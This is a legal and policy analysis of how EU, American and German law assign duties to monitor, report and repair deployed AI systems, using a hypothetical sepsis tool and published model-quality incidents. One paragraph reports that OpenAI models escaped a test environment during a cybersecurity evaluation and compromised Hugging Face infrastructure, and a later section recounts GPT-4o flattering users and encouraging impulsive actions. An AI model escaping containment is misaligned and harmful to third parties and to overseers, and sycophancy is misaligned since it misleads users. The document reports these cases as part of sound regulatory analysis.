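General-purpose models, such as large language models, which other companies build into many different products, follow a separate timetable. Developers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale harms such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Most of the developers concerned have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

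The code treats risk assessment as continuous. Signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose in advance, such as a date or a widening of access to the model. After release, they gather evidence from user feedback, incident reports and outside researchers. They send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. They update the report if they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. The deadlines for reporting incidents resemble those in Article 73, with an additional five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

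Commitment 8 of the code also requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on the allocation of responsibilities, as the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying, and provides a detailed checklist. Article 72 has no comparable detail, though developers of high-risk systems must include an accountability framework in their quality management systems.

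In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

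None of this would help the hospital much, because a model developer that watches for cyberattacks and weapons does not track missed sepsis cases. If the sepsis tool runs on someone else's general-purpose model, the tool's developer still has to do the monitoring. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the tool's developer needs to comply.

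### American and German duties

The United States has no general statute like Article 72, so the duty comes mainly from negligence. Section 10 of the 1998 Restatement makes a seller liable for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have warned. That is the case when:

- the seller knows of a substantial risk from the product, or ought to have found out about it
- the seller can identify the people to warn, and can assume they are unaware of the risk
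- a warning can reach them and they can act on it
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A company that sold a kettle over the counter twenty years ago often can't identify the buyer or deliver a warning. The developer of a hosted sepsis tool can do both, because it has a list of its customers and can put a message on their screens. Any dispute would probably be about how serious the risk was and whether the developer should have known about it. However, not every state recognizes a duty to warn after a sale.

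According to the official commentary on section 10, constant monitoring in the field is too burdensome for most sellers. A seller with reasonable grounds to suspect a new risk may still have to investigate it. Makers of prescription drugs and medical devices have traditionally had a continuing duty to test and monitor their products. A court could extend this stricter duty to hosted AI in other fields, because the developer's servers already process every case and checking those cases costs much less than tracking down physical products after sale.

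Section 11, on recalls, is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically required the recall, or if the seller started one voluntarily and handled it carelessly. An American developer that warned every hospital about the doubled miss rate might therefore meet its post-sale duties while leaving the faulty update in place. A patient would have a better chance arguing that the developer was careless to release the update.

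Based on section 823 of the Civil Code, German courts have developed a broader duty for manufacturers to observe their products. It includes collecting and evaluating incoming complaints (passive observation) and searching for problems (active observation), for instance in accident reports, specialist literature and experience with competitors' products.

Two cases from the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, offer analogies for monitoring AI after deployment. In 1981 the court considered fungicides that apple growers used against scab, a fungal disease. The fungus had become resistant, so the unchanged product no longer worked, and growers who trusted it had not sprayed anything else. The court accepted that a manufacturer may have to warn users when its product stops working in this way. A sepsis tool that misses more patients because the patients have changed raises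 much the same issue. In 1986 the court considered the death of a man riding a Honda motorcycle fitted with another company's fairing. It held that a manufacturer's duty to monitor its product can extend to dangers from other companies' accessories. By analogy, an AI developer might have to monitor what happens when deployers connect common outside tools to its model.

In German law too, a duty to observe a product does not always lead to a duty to repair it. In 2008 the same court rejected a care insurer's claim for the cost of refitting unsafe nursing beds. The manufacturer had to do what was necessary to avert the danger, and a warning could be enough.

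### Two partial views

Neither the developer nor the hospital has enough information to monitor the tool alone. The developer can see the tool's scores and alert rates at every customer and knows when each update happened, but it usually does not learn which patients had sepsis. The hospital has the diagnoses, but only for its own patients, and it may not know that the tool was updated.

By combining what they know, the hospital and the developer could detect a rise in missed cases that the hospital alone might not notice. The example hospital treats about 83 patients with sepsis a month. It would expect about one missed case a month before the update and two afterwards, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the developer had 100 such customers and received confirmed diagnoses from all of them, it would expect to see missed cases rise from about 83 to 167 a month, an increase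 that would be hard to mistake for chance.

The AI Act requires the hospital and the developer to share information with each other. The hospital reports what it finds under Article 26, and the developer analyses the data under Article 72. If the developer has reason to consider the system non-compliant, Article 20 requires it to correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system and to inform deployers. When the developer becomes aware of a risk, it must investigate the causes with the hospital that reported it. Because the developer's instructions largely determine what the hospital monitors, poor instructions reduce the quality of the data the hospital can report.

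The exchange could still fail. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires them to inform the developer only "where relevant" but does not specify who decides what is relevant. A hospital that counts alerts but never reviews missed cases has little to send. Diagnoses are also health data, and the Act does not change data protection law, so the hospital needs a lawful way to share them.

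The developer may also not share the information it receives. If three hospitals each report a few missed patients, the Act does not require the developer to pass those reports to a fourth, which may hear nothing until the developer takes corrective action. The hospital could ask for more in its contract, such as notice of every update in exchange for monthly figures on confirmed cases.

### Does the law punish those who look?

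A duty to monitor might seem to penalise the companies that take it seriously. Suppose two developers release equally faulty updates in January. The first compares its system's alerts with patients' diagnoses every month and finds a rise in errors in March. It must then act, and a patient injured in May can use its monitoring records to prove that it knew about the fault. The second developer never checks, so it has no such records and can tell the court that it did not know.

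The law can also count what a party should have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. If a reasonable developer would have found the rise by April, a court may be able to treat the second developer as if it had known then, depending on how each duty is worded.

| Duty | What triggers it | Does "should have known" count? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer corrects the system (AI Act, Article 20) | It considers, or has reason to consider, the system non-compliant | Yes |
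| Developer reports a serious incident (Article 73) | It becomes aware of the incident and of a likely causal link | Probably not |
| Deployer informs others and suspends use (Article 26) | It has reason to consider that there is a risk | Yes |
| Deployer reports a serious incident (Article 26) | It has identified the incident | Probably not |
| American seller warns customers (section 10) | It knows or reasonably should know of a substantial risk | Yes |
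| German manufacturer warns or takes other action | Reasonable observation would reveal the danger | Yes |

Under the ordinary meaning of Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a developer that never monitors its deployed system may never trigger the 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents. It would still breach Article 72, which requires monitoring.

Constructive knowledge reduces the advantage of ignorance but doesn't remove it. A patient who sues the second developer has to show what reasonable monitoring would have found, and when, even though the developer never collected the data needed to show this. The standard also risks being circular, because if no developer in the industry compares alerts with diagnoses, perhaps a reasonable developer wouldn't either.

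American courts dealt with a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast after their crews missed the weather warnings because neither tug had a working radio. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that had a cheap way to learn about missed patients and did not use it.

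Article 72 avoids the circularity more directly, since a developer cannot excuse itself by showing that its competitors don't monitor either. But because the article lacks detail, a developer that reviews diagnoses once a year can say that it has a monitoring system, even though it might not learn about a faulty January update until December. The Commission's guidance could make this defence harder if it recommended how often to check each kind of system.

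The rules on fines also favour companies that monitor their systems. Under Article 99, authorities consider whether a company reported its own infringement, how well it cooperated and whether it acted negligently or deliberately. Honesty does not reduce the compensation a developer owes each injured patient, but it may reduce the number of patients injured. If the first developer withdraws its update in March, it avoids the injuries that the second developer's update keeps causing in April and May. The first developer's charts seriously damage its defence in court only if it finds the rise and leaves the update in place.

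## Detecting a change and fixing the date of notice

A repair window starts on the date of notice, so the parties need to establish that date. But an AI system can get worse weeks before anyone detects the change, and it can take weeks more to find the cause. The developer and the deployer also see different signs, so they may disagree in good faith about the date.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

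A hosted model can change in two ways while the deployer does nothing. *Auditing a Moving Target*, the November 2026 study of fairness audits, distinguishes product drift from version drift. Product drift is the replacement or withdrawal of a model. In version drift, the model stays the same but the developer changes how it runs, for instance the hardware, the safety filters or the default settings. The deployer may see the same model name in either case. Developers usually publish the date of a replacement but seldom the date of a change in how a model runs, so the date of notice is harder to establish for version drift.

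The study tested whether an audit still describes a model a year later. A language model read a startup pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each part of the study, the pitch stayed the same and only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Each run gave a model each of 216 founder profiles 25 times. The study tested four models in September 2025, six in September 2026, and six again five weeks later with extra pitches, for a total of 248,400 requests.

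By the second round, Google and Mistral had shut down their original models, and a hosting company had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service the study used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its original, dated name, and its answers had changed. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more than other founders on average. In September 2026 the gap was €12,966, and a preference for French names over white American ones had disappeared. The prompts were identical, so their wording cannot explain the difference, and a repeat five weeks later was close to the September result.

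Still, this evidence is limited. The study tracked nine such effects, and together they differed between the two years by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). None differed clearly on its own after correction for the small number of names and the nine tests, so a deployer that watched only one would have struggled to prove that anything had changed. The study also doesn't show whether OpenAI changed how it ran GPT-4.1 or silently swapped the model, so "version drift" is an interpretation. In Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the gap between elite and other founders grew by about €34,000 in five weeks while the model label in the responses stayed the same. With only one repeat per model, this could be a real change or noise.

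A replacement model can differ from its predecessor in ways that a narrow monitor would miss. With DeepSeek's older model, founders from elite universities were 7 percentage points more likely than others to get funding, and with its successor they were 33 points more likely. But a fund that monitored only the amounts that funded founders received would have recorded an improvement, because the difference between the two groups fell from about €30,000 to €9,000.

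Published dates are of limited help in fixing the date of notice. From 8 October 2026 Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and disclosed this in a changelog, not in the model's responses. Developers promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model. In the two cases the study could check, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months where their policies stated six, although OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. None of the standard contracts guaranteed a stable model, although large customers may negotiate better terms. On version drift, OpenAI states in its documentation that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and can alter a model's output, but it gives no dates.

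A court could reasonably hold that a hospital should read its supplier's changelog. But a changelog entry only gives notice that something changed, and the legal question is when a party should have known that the change was harmful. Recognizing harm usually requires data on outcomes.

### How many cases it takes to see a doubling

Take the sepsis tool whose miss rate rises from 1% to 2% after an update. Suppose that someone checks every confirmed sepsis diagnosis against the tool's earlier flags. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 1%, and they want an 80% chance of catching a rise to 2% (statisticians call this 80% power). The number of cases they need is roughly

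n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)]² ≈ 790

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In 790 cases the tool would miss about eight patients at the old rate and sixteen at the new one. An alarm at 13 misses comes close to both targets.

Reviewing 790 cases takes eight weeks at 100 cases a week. The example hospital has only about 19 sepsis patients a week and would need more than nine months, so the eight-week figure applies to a group of five such hospitals that pool their cases. Regardless of the speed of review, by the 790th case the tool will have missed about eight more patients than it would have at the old rate.

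The calculation also assumes that the 1% is a fixed standard, such as a rate the developer declared. If the hospital has to estimate the old rate from its own files, it needs about 1,800 cases from before the update and another 1,800 from after it.

It is tempting to test every week instead. But a weekly test at the 5% level raises 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year on average, and each of them might start a legal clock. In practice the five hospitals can't set the level at exactly 5%, because misses come in whole numbers. With 100 cases a week, and looking only at the latest week, they would have these options:

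| Misses in a week that raise an alarm | False alarms at a 1% miss rate | Average wait to catch a rise to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | About four a year | 3 weeks |
| 4 or more | About one a year | 7 weeks |
| 5 or more | About one every six years | 20 weeks |
| 6 or more | About one every 36 years | 65 weeks |

Adding up the evidence from week to week works better than judging each week alone, but it does not remove the trade-off between false alarms and delay.

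Anyone who still has both versions of the tool can check for a change much faster by running them on the same stored patient records and counting the patients with sepsis whom only one version misses. If the new version misses everyone the old one missed plus another 1% of patients with sepsis, testing about 670 past patients with sepsis would give an 80% chance of finding at least five whom only the new version misses. Five such patients, and none whom only the old version misses, would be enough to indicate that the new version is worse, because if the two were equally good, all five would be missed by the new version only about 3% of the time. The records can come from last year's files, so nobody has to wait for new patients.

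An even simpler check is to send the tool the same stored records every week. A conventional prediction model should return the same scores each time, so any difference shows that the software or its settings have changed. It doesn't show whether the change is harmful. Language models' answers vary from run to run, so the comparison is noisier. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide by staff at the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends running such regression tests continuously and cautions that a single passing run is weak evidence.

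Stored records cannot reveal a change in the patients themselves. To detect one, many monitoring systems compare recent inputs with earlier ones, because inputs are available immediately and outcomes may take months. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested a rule of this kind on 1.35 million loans. Each year it measured how much the new borrowers differed from the previous year's, and how well the model's predictions had matched repayments. If the borrowers had changed little, the rule took no action, even if the predictions had become worse. The same rule would also take no action after the hospital's faulty update, because the update changes the tool, not the patients.

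The choice of thresholds matters as much as the choice of signal. Rahman and Tabassum tried 69 combinations of thresholds on the same data and got 23 different histories of when to retrain or adjust the model. A developer that picks its own thresholds therefore has a good deal of control over the date its alarm goes off.

### Documented episodes

Few companies publish the dates on which a deployed model got worse. OpenAI and Anthropic have done so several times.

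OpenAI reacted fastest in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday. Automated tests and a small trial with users had looked good, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Whether the testers' remarks amounted to notice is debatable, because they were vague but gave OpenAI a reason to test further.

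The three infrastructure bugs that affected Anthropic's Claude models in August 2025 took longer to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the first as a routing error that sent some requests to the wrong servers. It started on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Users had been complaining since early August, but the complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Internal privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

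Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced a month of complaints to three changes. The first was deliberate: Anthropic made the model reason less by default and explained this to users at the time. The second was a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests missed it, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The third was an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with it, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

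The slowest case was also the least serious. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how successive models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 came out, OpenAI found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" nearly three times as often as before, but did not think this especially alarming. It found the cause only after GPT-5.4. When training a "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about such creatures, and the habit spread to answers outside that personality. GPT-5.5 was already in training when the cause was found, so it had the habit too.

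| Episode | Start | First signs | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 24–25 April 2025 | Testers' doubts before launch; clear by 27 April | New instructions 27 April; rollback from 28 April |
| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | Complaints in early August | Fix from 4 September; Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud complete by 16 September |
| Claude: corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | Complaints in late August | 2 September |
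| Claude: fault in choosing words | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Complaints in late August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | Complaints soon after | 7 April |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Complaints of forgetfulness | 10 April |
| Claude Code: short answers | 16 April 2026 | A drop in a broader test | 20 April |
| Goblins | By November 2025 | November 2025 | Partial in March 2026; back in GPT-5.5 |

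Apart from the goblin case, corrections began between three days and five weeks after the change. Even the companies' own dates are not entirely firm. In *Anthropic status* (2025), published on 9 September, the programmer Willison quoted a notice from Anthropic that dated the Haiku 3.5 bug from 26 August to 5 September. In its later postmortem, Anthropic dated the rollback to 4 September and gave both 25 and 26 August for the faulty code. On 12 September, the company also added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025). A difference of one day could decide a lawsuit if liability shifted at a deadline.

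These episodes are probably a poor guide to how quickly a hospital would find a fault. Millions of people use ChatGPT and Claude, and they complain when the answers get worse. A patient whom the sepsis tool misses doesn't know it was supposed to flag anything. The companies also chose to publish these accounts, and they couldn't have written about a change that nobody detected.

### Choosing the day the clock starts

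The starting point could plausibly be the first user complaint, a statistical alarm, confirmation of the cause, or a formal notice from one party to the other. Suppose the five hospitals receive the faulty update on 1 March. The dates below and the 30-day repair window are invented.

| Starting point | Date | End of a 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse complains that the tool missed an obvious case | 10 March | 9 April |
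| The 790-case test raises an alarm | 26 April | 26 May |
| The developer confirms that the update is the cause | 20 May | 19 June |
| The hospitals send a formal notice | 1 June | 1 July |

The tool misses about one extra patient a week across the five hospitals, or about twelve between 9 April and 1 July. Whether their injuries fall before or after the deadline depends only on the date from which the deadline is counted.

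Starting the repair period at the first complaint protects patients best, but large products attract complaints all the time, most of them unrelated to any change, so a repair period would almost always be running. A hospital that wanted an early deadline could send a vague complaint after every update. The developer could respond by making complaints hard to file or by recording them as usage questions.

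A statistical alarm is more objective, provided that neither side can tune it. The developer could set the weekly threshold at six misses and wait more than a year, on average, for an alarm. A hospital could make alarms more likely by testing many groups of patients separately. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the measure, the baseline and the threshold before the tool goes live.

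An alarm from a properly run test can still be false. If one test period in ten contains a real doubling, 64% of the alarms from the 790-case test are genuine, but if only one in fifty does, about a quarter are. An alarm soon after a known update therefore deserves more weight than one that doesn't follow a known change.

Starting the repair period only when the cause is confirmed would avoid almost all false alarms, but it would reward a developer for investigating slowly, and the period might never begin. Anthropic suspected that one of its bugs affected Sonnet 4 as well as Haiku 3.5, but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 after an extensive investigation. It rolled back the change for Sonnet 4 anyway. A developer can often limit the harm in this way before it understands the fault.

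Formal notice suits contracts because it gives the clearest date. However, the hospital may delay sending notice, because doing so also proves that it knew about the fault. The developer can draft the contract so that a notice counts only if it includes evidence that the developer alone holds. And if the developer finds the fault itself, no deadline starts until a customer sends notice.

American rules for medical devices offer a partial model, although they set deadlines for reporting, not repair. Under eCFR's *§ 803.50*, in the online edition of US federal regulations, a manufacturer must report within 30 calendar days of becoming aware of information "from any source" that reasonably suggests its device may have contributed to certain kinds of harm, even if the cause is unconfirmed. Under eCFR's *§ 803.53*, the limit is five working days once the manufacturer becomes aware that an event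 requires remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The rule expressly allows that awareness to come from a trend analysis, so the five days can begin when a monitoring chart reveals the need for action.

The device rules also specify whose knowledge counts. Under *21 CFR Part 803* (2024), a manufacturer is considered aware of an event that it must report within 30 days as soon as any employee is aware of it. For the remedial action that triggers the five-day limit, someone in a narrower group must know, such as certain managers or people who handle adverse event reports. Without a rule on whose knowledge counts, a developer could argue that the support agent who read the nurse's complaint was too junior.

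A lifecycle scheme could borrow this low threshold and soften its effect. An alarm, or a complaint with specific cases attached, would give the developer perhaps a week to compare the old and new versions on stored patient records. If the comparison confirmed the rise, or if the developer did not make it within the week, the repair window would run from the date of the alarm. The developer would spend a week checking a false alarm and would gain nothing by dragging out the investigation. This works for updates, but when the patient population changes there is no older version to compare, so the parties would have to wait for more outcomes.

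The same arithmetic shows roughly when a party should have known about a change, which matters when nobody was monitoring. The example hospital would need nine months to reach 790 cases. A developer with 100 such customers that all send confirmed diagnoses would reach that number in three days. Even allowing several weeks for the diagnoses to arrive, a court could find that the developer should have known by April and that a single hospital could not have known before winter.

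### Proving what a party knew

To use any of these dates, a claimant has to prove when the tool changed and what each company could see at the time. Most of that evidence is stored on the developer's servers.

*Auditing a Moving Target* is a useful example because its own records had gaps. The study could rule out a change in its prompts because it had saved every prompt in full in 2025. But its software had not stored the model label returned with each response that year, and OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough to fill the gap. From 2026 the study logged every label. The paper recommends that every response carry the model name the deployer requested, the model that answered, and a fingerprint of the configuration. Claude Fable 5.1's results suggest why the label alone may not be enough.

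For the sepsis tool, a usable file would contain:

- the version and settings behind each score, with the date of every change
- the hospital's alert threshold and any changes to it
- confirmed diagnoses, matched to the tool's earlier scores
- the date of each alarm or complaint, and who read it
- a working copy of the previous version.

A company that keeps every record for years to protect itself in court also holds years of sensitive data, which conflicts with privacy. Anthropic's limits on reading conversations slowed its engineers down, but users had good reason to want those limits.

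Poor records may themselves breach the EU's AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk AI agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. The technical standards meant to specify what to log were still working drafts in January 2026.

A company that kept poor records should not be able to plead ignorance because of them. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds this principle into a formula for dividing responsibility. Each party's share is proportional to how much it raised the probability of the harm, multiplied by one if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm and by zero if not. Foreseeability depends on what a reasonably informed actor in that role should have anticipated, so missing documentation is no excuse. For the hospital's update, the increase in probability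 is the extra percentage point of missed patients. The foreseeability factor changes from zero to one on the date of notice, so the developer owes nothing to a patient injured the day before and its full share to one injured the day after. Courts can weigh degrees of fault more finely, but a fixed date of notice would push them toward the same all-or-nothing result.

Article 9 of the new EU Product Liability Directive also lets courts order a company to hand over its records once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the company can rebut that presumption.

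The presumption is weak against a developer that never logged anything, because the disclosure duty covers only evidence "at its disposal". Article 10 contains another presumption, for products that breach mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A patient could argue that the AI Act's logging rules are such requirements, but it is not clear that a court would agree. Both presumptions concern the defect and the causal link, not the date of knowledge, since strict liability does not depend on what the producer knew. A scheme that moves liability at a deadline would need its own presumption about when the producer knew.

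American courts can order broad disclosure but are cautious about penalising a party for losing data. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a party only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. The duty to preserve records generally begins when a party should anticipate litigation. A developer that routinely deletes old versions of its system after 90 days will probably face no penalty if nobody has yet threatened to sue.

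English law is more helpful to a patient when the defendant failed to monitor. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a former employee of a ferry company had lost hearing, and the company had failed to measure the noise its employees worked in. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty makes evidence hard to obtain risks adverse findings, and that courts should then judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. By analogy, a developer with a duty to monitor could not rely on the absence of figures that monitoring would have produced.

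A legislator could turn this into a rule about dates. If the developer cannot show when the tool changed, the court would presume that it changed right after the last date on which the records show it working properly, and that the developer should have known as soon as reasonable monitoring could have detected the change. The developer could rebut either presumption with other evidence. Hospitals would need a matching rule, because a hospital that never reviews missed cases also leaves no way to date a change. Keeping every old version running would be expensive for small developers, but storing a copy that they can restart for comparison would be enough.

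## Repair deadlines and what counts as a repair

A date of notice is only useful if a deadline follows from it. Hardly any law gives a number of days for repairing an AI model, but many deadlines exist for related problems, ranging from 24 hours to 90 days. They are easy to confuse because they apply to four different tasks:

- reporting: telling an authority, a customer or the public about the problem
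- containment: limiting the harm for the time being, for instance by going back to an older version
- repair: correcting the fault
- cure: ending a breach of the law in time to avoid a penalty.

A company can fix an AI system, disclose its use or report a fault without doing the other two. A hospital that breaks the law by not telling patients it uses AI can cure the breach by telling them, even if its sepsis tool still misses 2% of cases. A developer that quietly fixes the tool has repaired it but may still have broken a duty to report the fault.

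For patients, containment matters most. If the developer of the sepsis tool has 100 customers like the example hospital, the faulty update causes 1,000 extra missed cases a year, or 2.7 a day. If the developer rolls back the update within two days of notice, the tool misses five or six extra patients in that time. If the update stays in place during the repair, the number is about 58 after three weeks, 164 after 60 days and 247 after 90 days. A long repair period can therefore be acceptable if the developer has already contained the fault.

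### Existing deadlines

Under Article 20 of the EU's AI Act, a developer that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must take corrective action "immediately". Under Article 79, if a national authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act, it orders corrective action within a period it chooses. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, that period is at most 15 working days, or less if another EU product law sets a shorter limit.

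Neither article sets a repair deadline in the strict sense, because the developer can also comply by withdrawing or recalling the system. A developer that needs three months to retrain a model can still meet a three-week limit by taking the model out of use.

The other deadlines in the table come from laws and policies. The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of software and connected products. Section 30120 of title 49 of the United States Code governs vehicle recalls. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, published *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* in 2016. Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for security flaws in widely used software. Texas and Colorado have laws on AI.

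| Rule | Task | Time allowed | Clock starts when | If the company misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | Contain or repair | "Immediately" | The developer has reason to consider the system non-compliant | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 79 | Contain or repair | At most 15 working days | The authority orders action | The authority restricts, withdraws or recalls the system |
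| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Report | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice; a final report follows | The manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw, or of a severe security incident | Fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| US vehicle recalls | Repair | 60 days, unless the government extends it | The owner brings in the vehicle | The delay counts as evidence of failure to repair in a reasonable time |
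| FDA guidance | Report and contain, then repair | 30 days, then 60 days in total | The manufacturer learns of a flaw with an unacceptable risk | It loses an exemption from a formal report |
| Project Zero | Repair | 90 days, or seven if attackers already use the flaw | Project Zero tells the software's maker | Project Zero publishes the details |
| Texas AI law | Cure | 60 days | The attorney general gives notice | Civil penalties |
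| Colorado AI law | Cure | 60 days, if the attorney general considers a cure possible | The company receives notice | The attorney general may sue |

Some of these rules do not apply yet. Article 20 takes effect in December 2027 or August 2028, along with the other duties on high-risk systems. Article 79 already applies, but most of the requirements it would enforce against high-risk systems do not yet. Manufacturers have had to report under the Cyber Resilience Act since 11 September 2026.

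The vehicle rule is the closest to a true repair window. A manufacturer that does not repair a vehicle adequately within a reasonable time must replace it or refund its price, less depreciation. But the 60 days can begin well after the manufacturer discovers the defect, because a visit to the garage before the date in the recall notice does not start them, and a manufacturer that is waiting for parts can name a later date. The developer of a hosted AI tool would not need this allowance, because it can repair the tool for every customer at once.

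The FDA lets a manufacturer skip reporting a correction if it warns customers and offers interim protection within 30 days, distributes a tested fix within 60, knows of no death or serious injury from the flaw, and belongs to a group that shares security information. Project Zero has no legal power, so it relies on publicity. If the software's maker releases a patch in time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before publishing details of the flaw, which gives users time to install the patch.

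The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code, took effect in January 2026. The attorney general cannot sue if, before the 60th day after notice, the company cures the violation and sends a written statement with supporting documents. The company must also confirm that it has changed its policies as needed to prevent a repeat. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation that the company fails to cure, $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing one. The law does not prescribe any test to show that a system now works properly.

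Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a narrower law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law as focused on transparency and consumer rights. The law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must tell deployers about material updates "within a reasonable time", and public release notes are enough only if the developer also alerts each deployer directly. The attorney general need not offer a cure period for knowing or repeated violations, and the cure provision expires on 1 January 2030.

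Colorado's law may take effect before enforcement begins. The AI company xAI sued over the earlier act in April 2026. According to the legal news site LawFuel, enforcement of both acts is on hold until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI is to file within 28 days of the state finishing its rules. In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) reported in October that enforcement was still suspended.

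Texas gives a company a defence if it discovers the violation through its own testing or feedback from others, whereas in Colorado a company that finds a violation and leaves it in place risks losing the cure period, because it then violates the law knowingly. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks Colorado to treat violations as "knowing" or "repeated" only if they are systemic or uncorrected. The Chamber represents business and generally wants more leniency, but it is right that a company that monitors its system should not lose the chance to correct an isolated error.

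Almost none of these deadlines would cover the sepsis tool's higher miss rate. In the EU, the procedure in medical device law probably applies instead of Article 79, and under it the authority sets a "reasonable period". The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, and Colorado's main duties do not apply to devices that the FDA oversees. The Texas law mostly prohibits intentional misconduct, such as designing a system to encourage self-harm. The FDA's 30- and 60-day deadlines concern cybersecurity, and a tool can miss more patients without having a security flaw.

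### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

The best evidence comes from software security, where researchers can count the days between the report of a flaw and the release of a patch. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) uses records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, and from the website SecurityFocus. It estimates that software makers were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public. If a company had a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, disclosure would raise that to about 2.5% and cut the average wait from 100 days to 40.

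At the time, CERT normally published a flaw 45 days after telling the software's maker, whether or not a patch was ready. The study therefore supports the idea that the threat of publication makes deadlines effective. However, disclosure was not random, so news of an attack could have prompted both the disclosure and a faster patch. The study did account for severity and found similar results in a second dataset.

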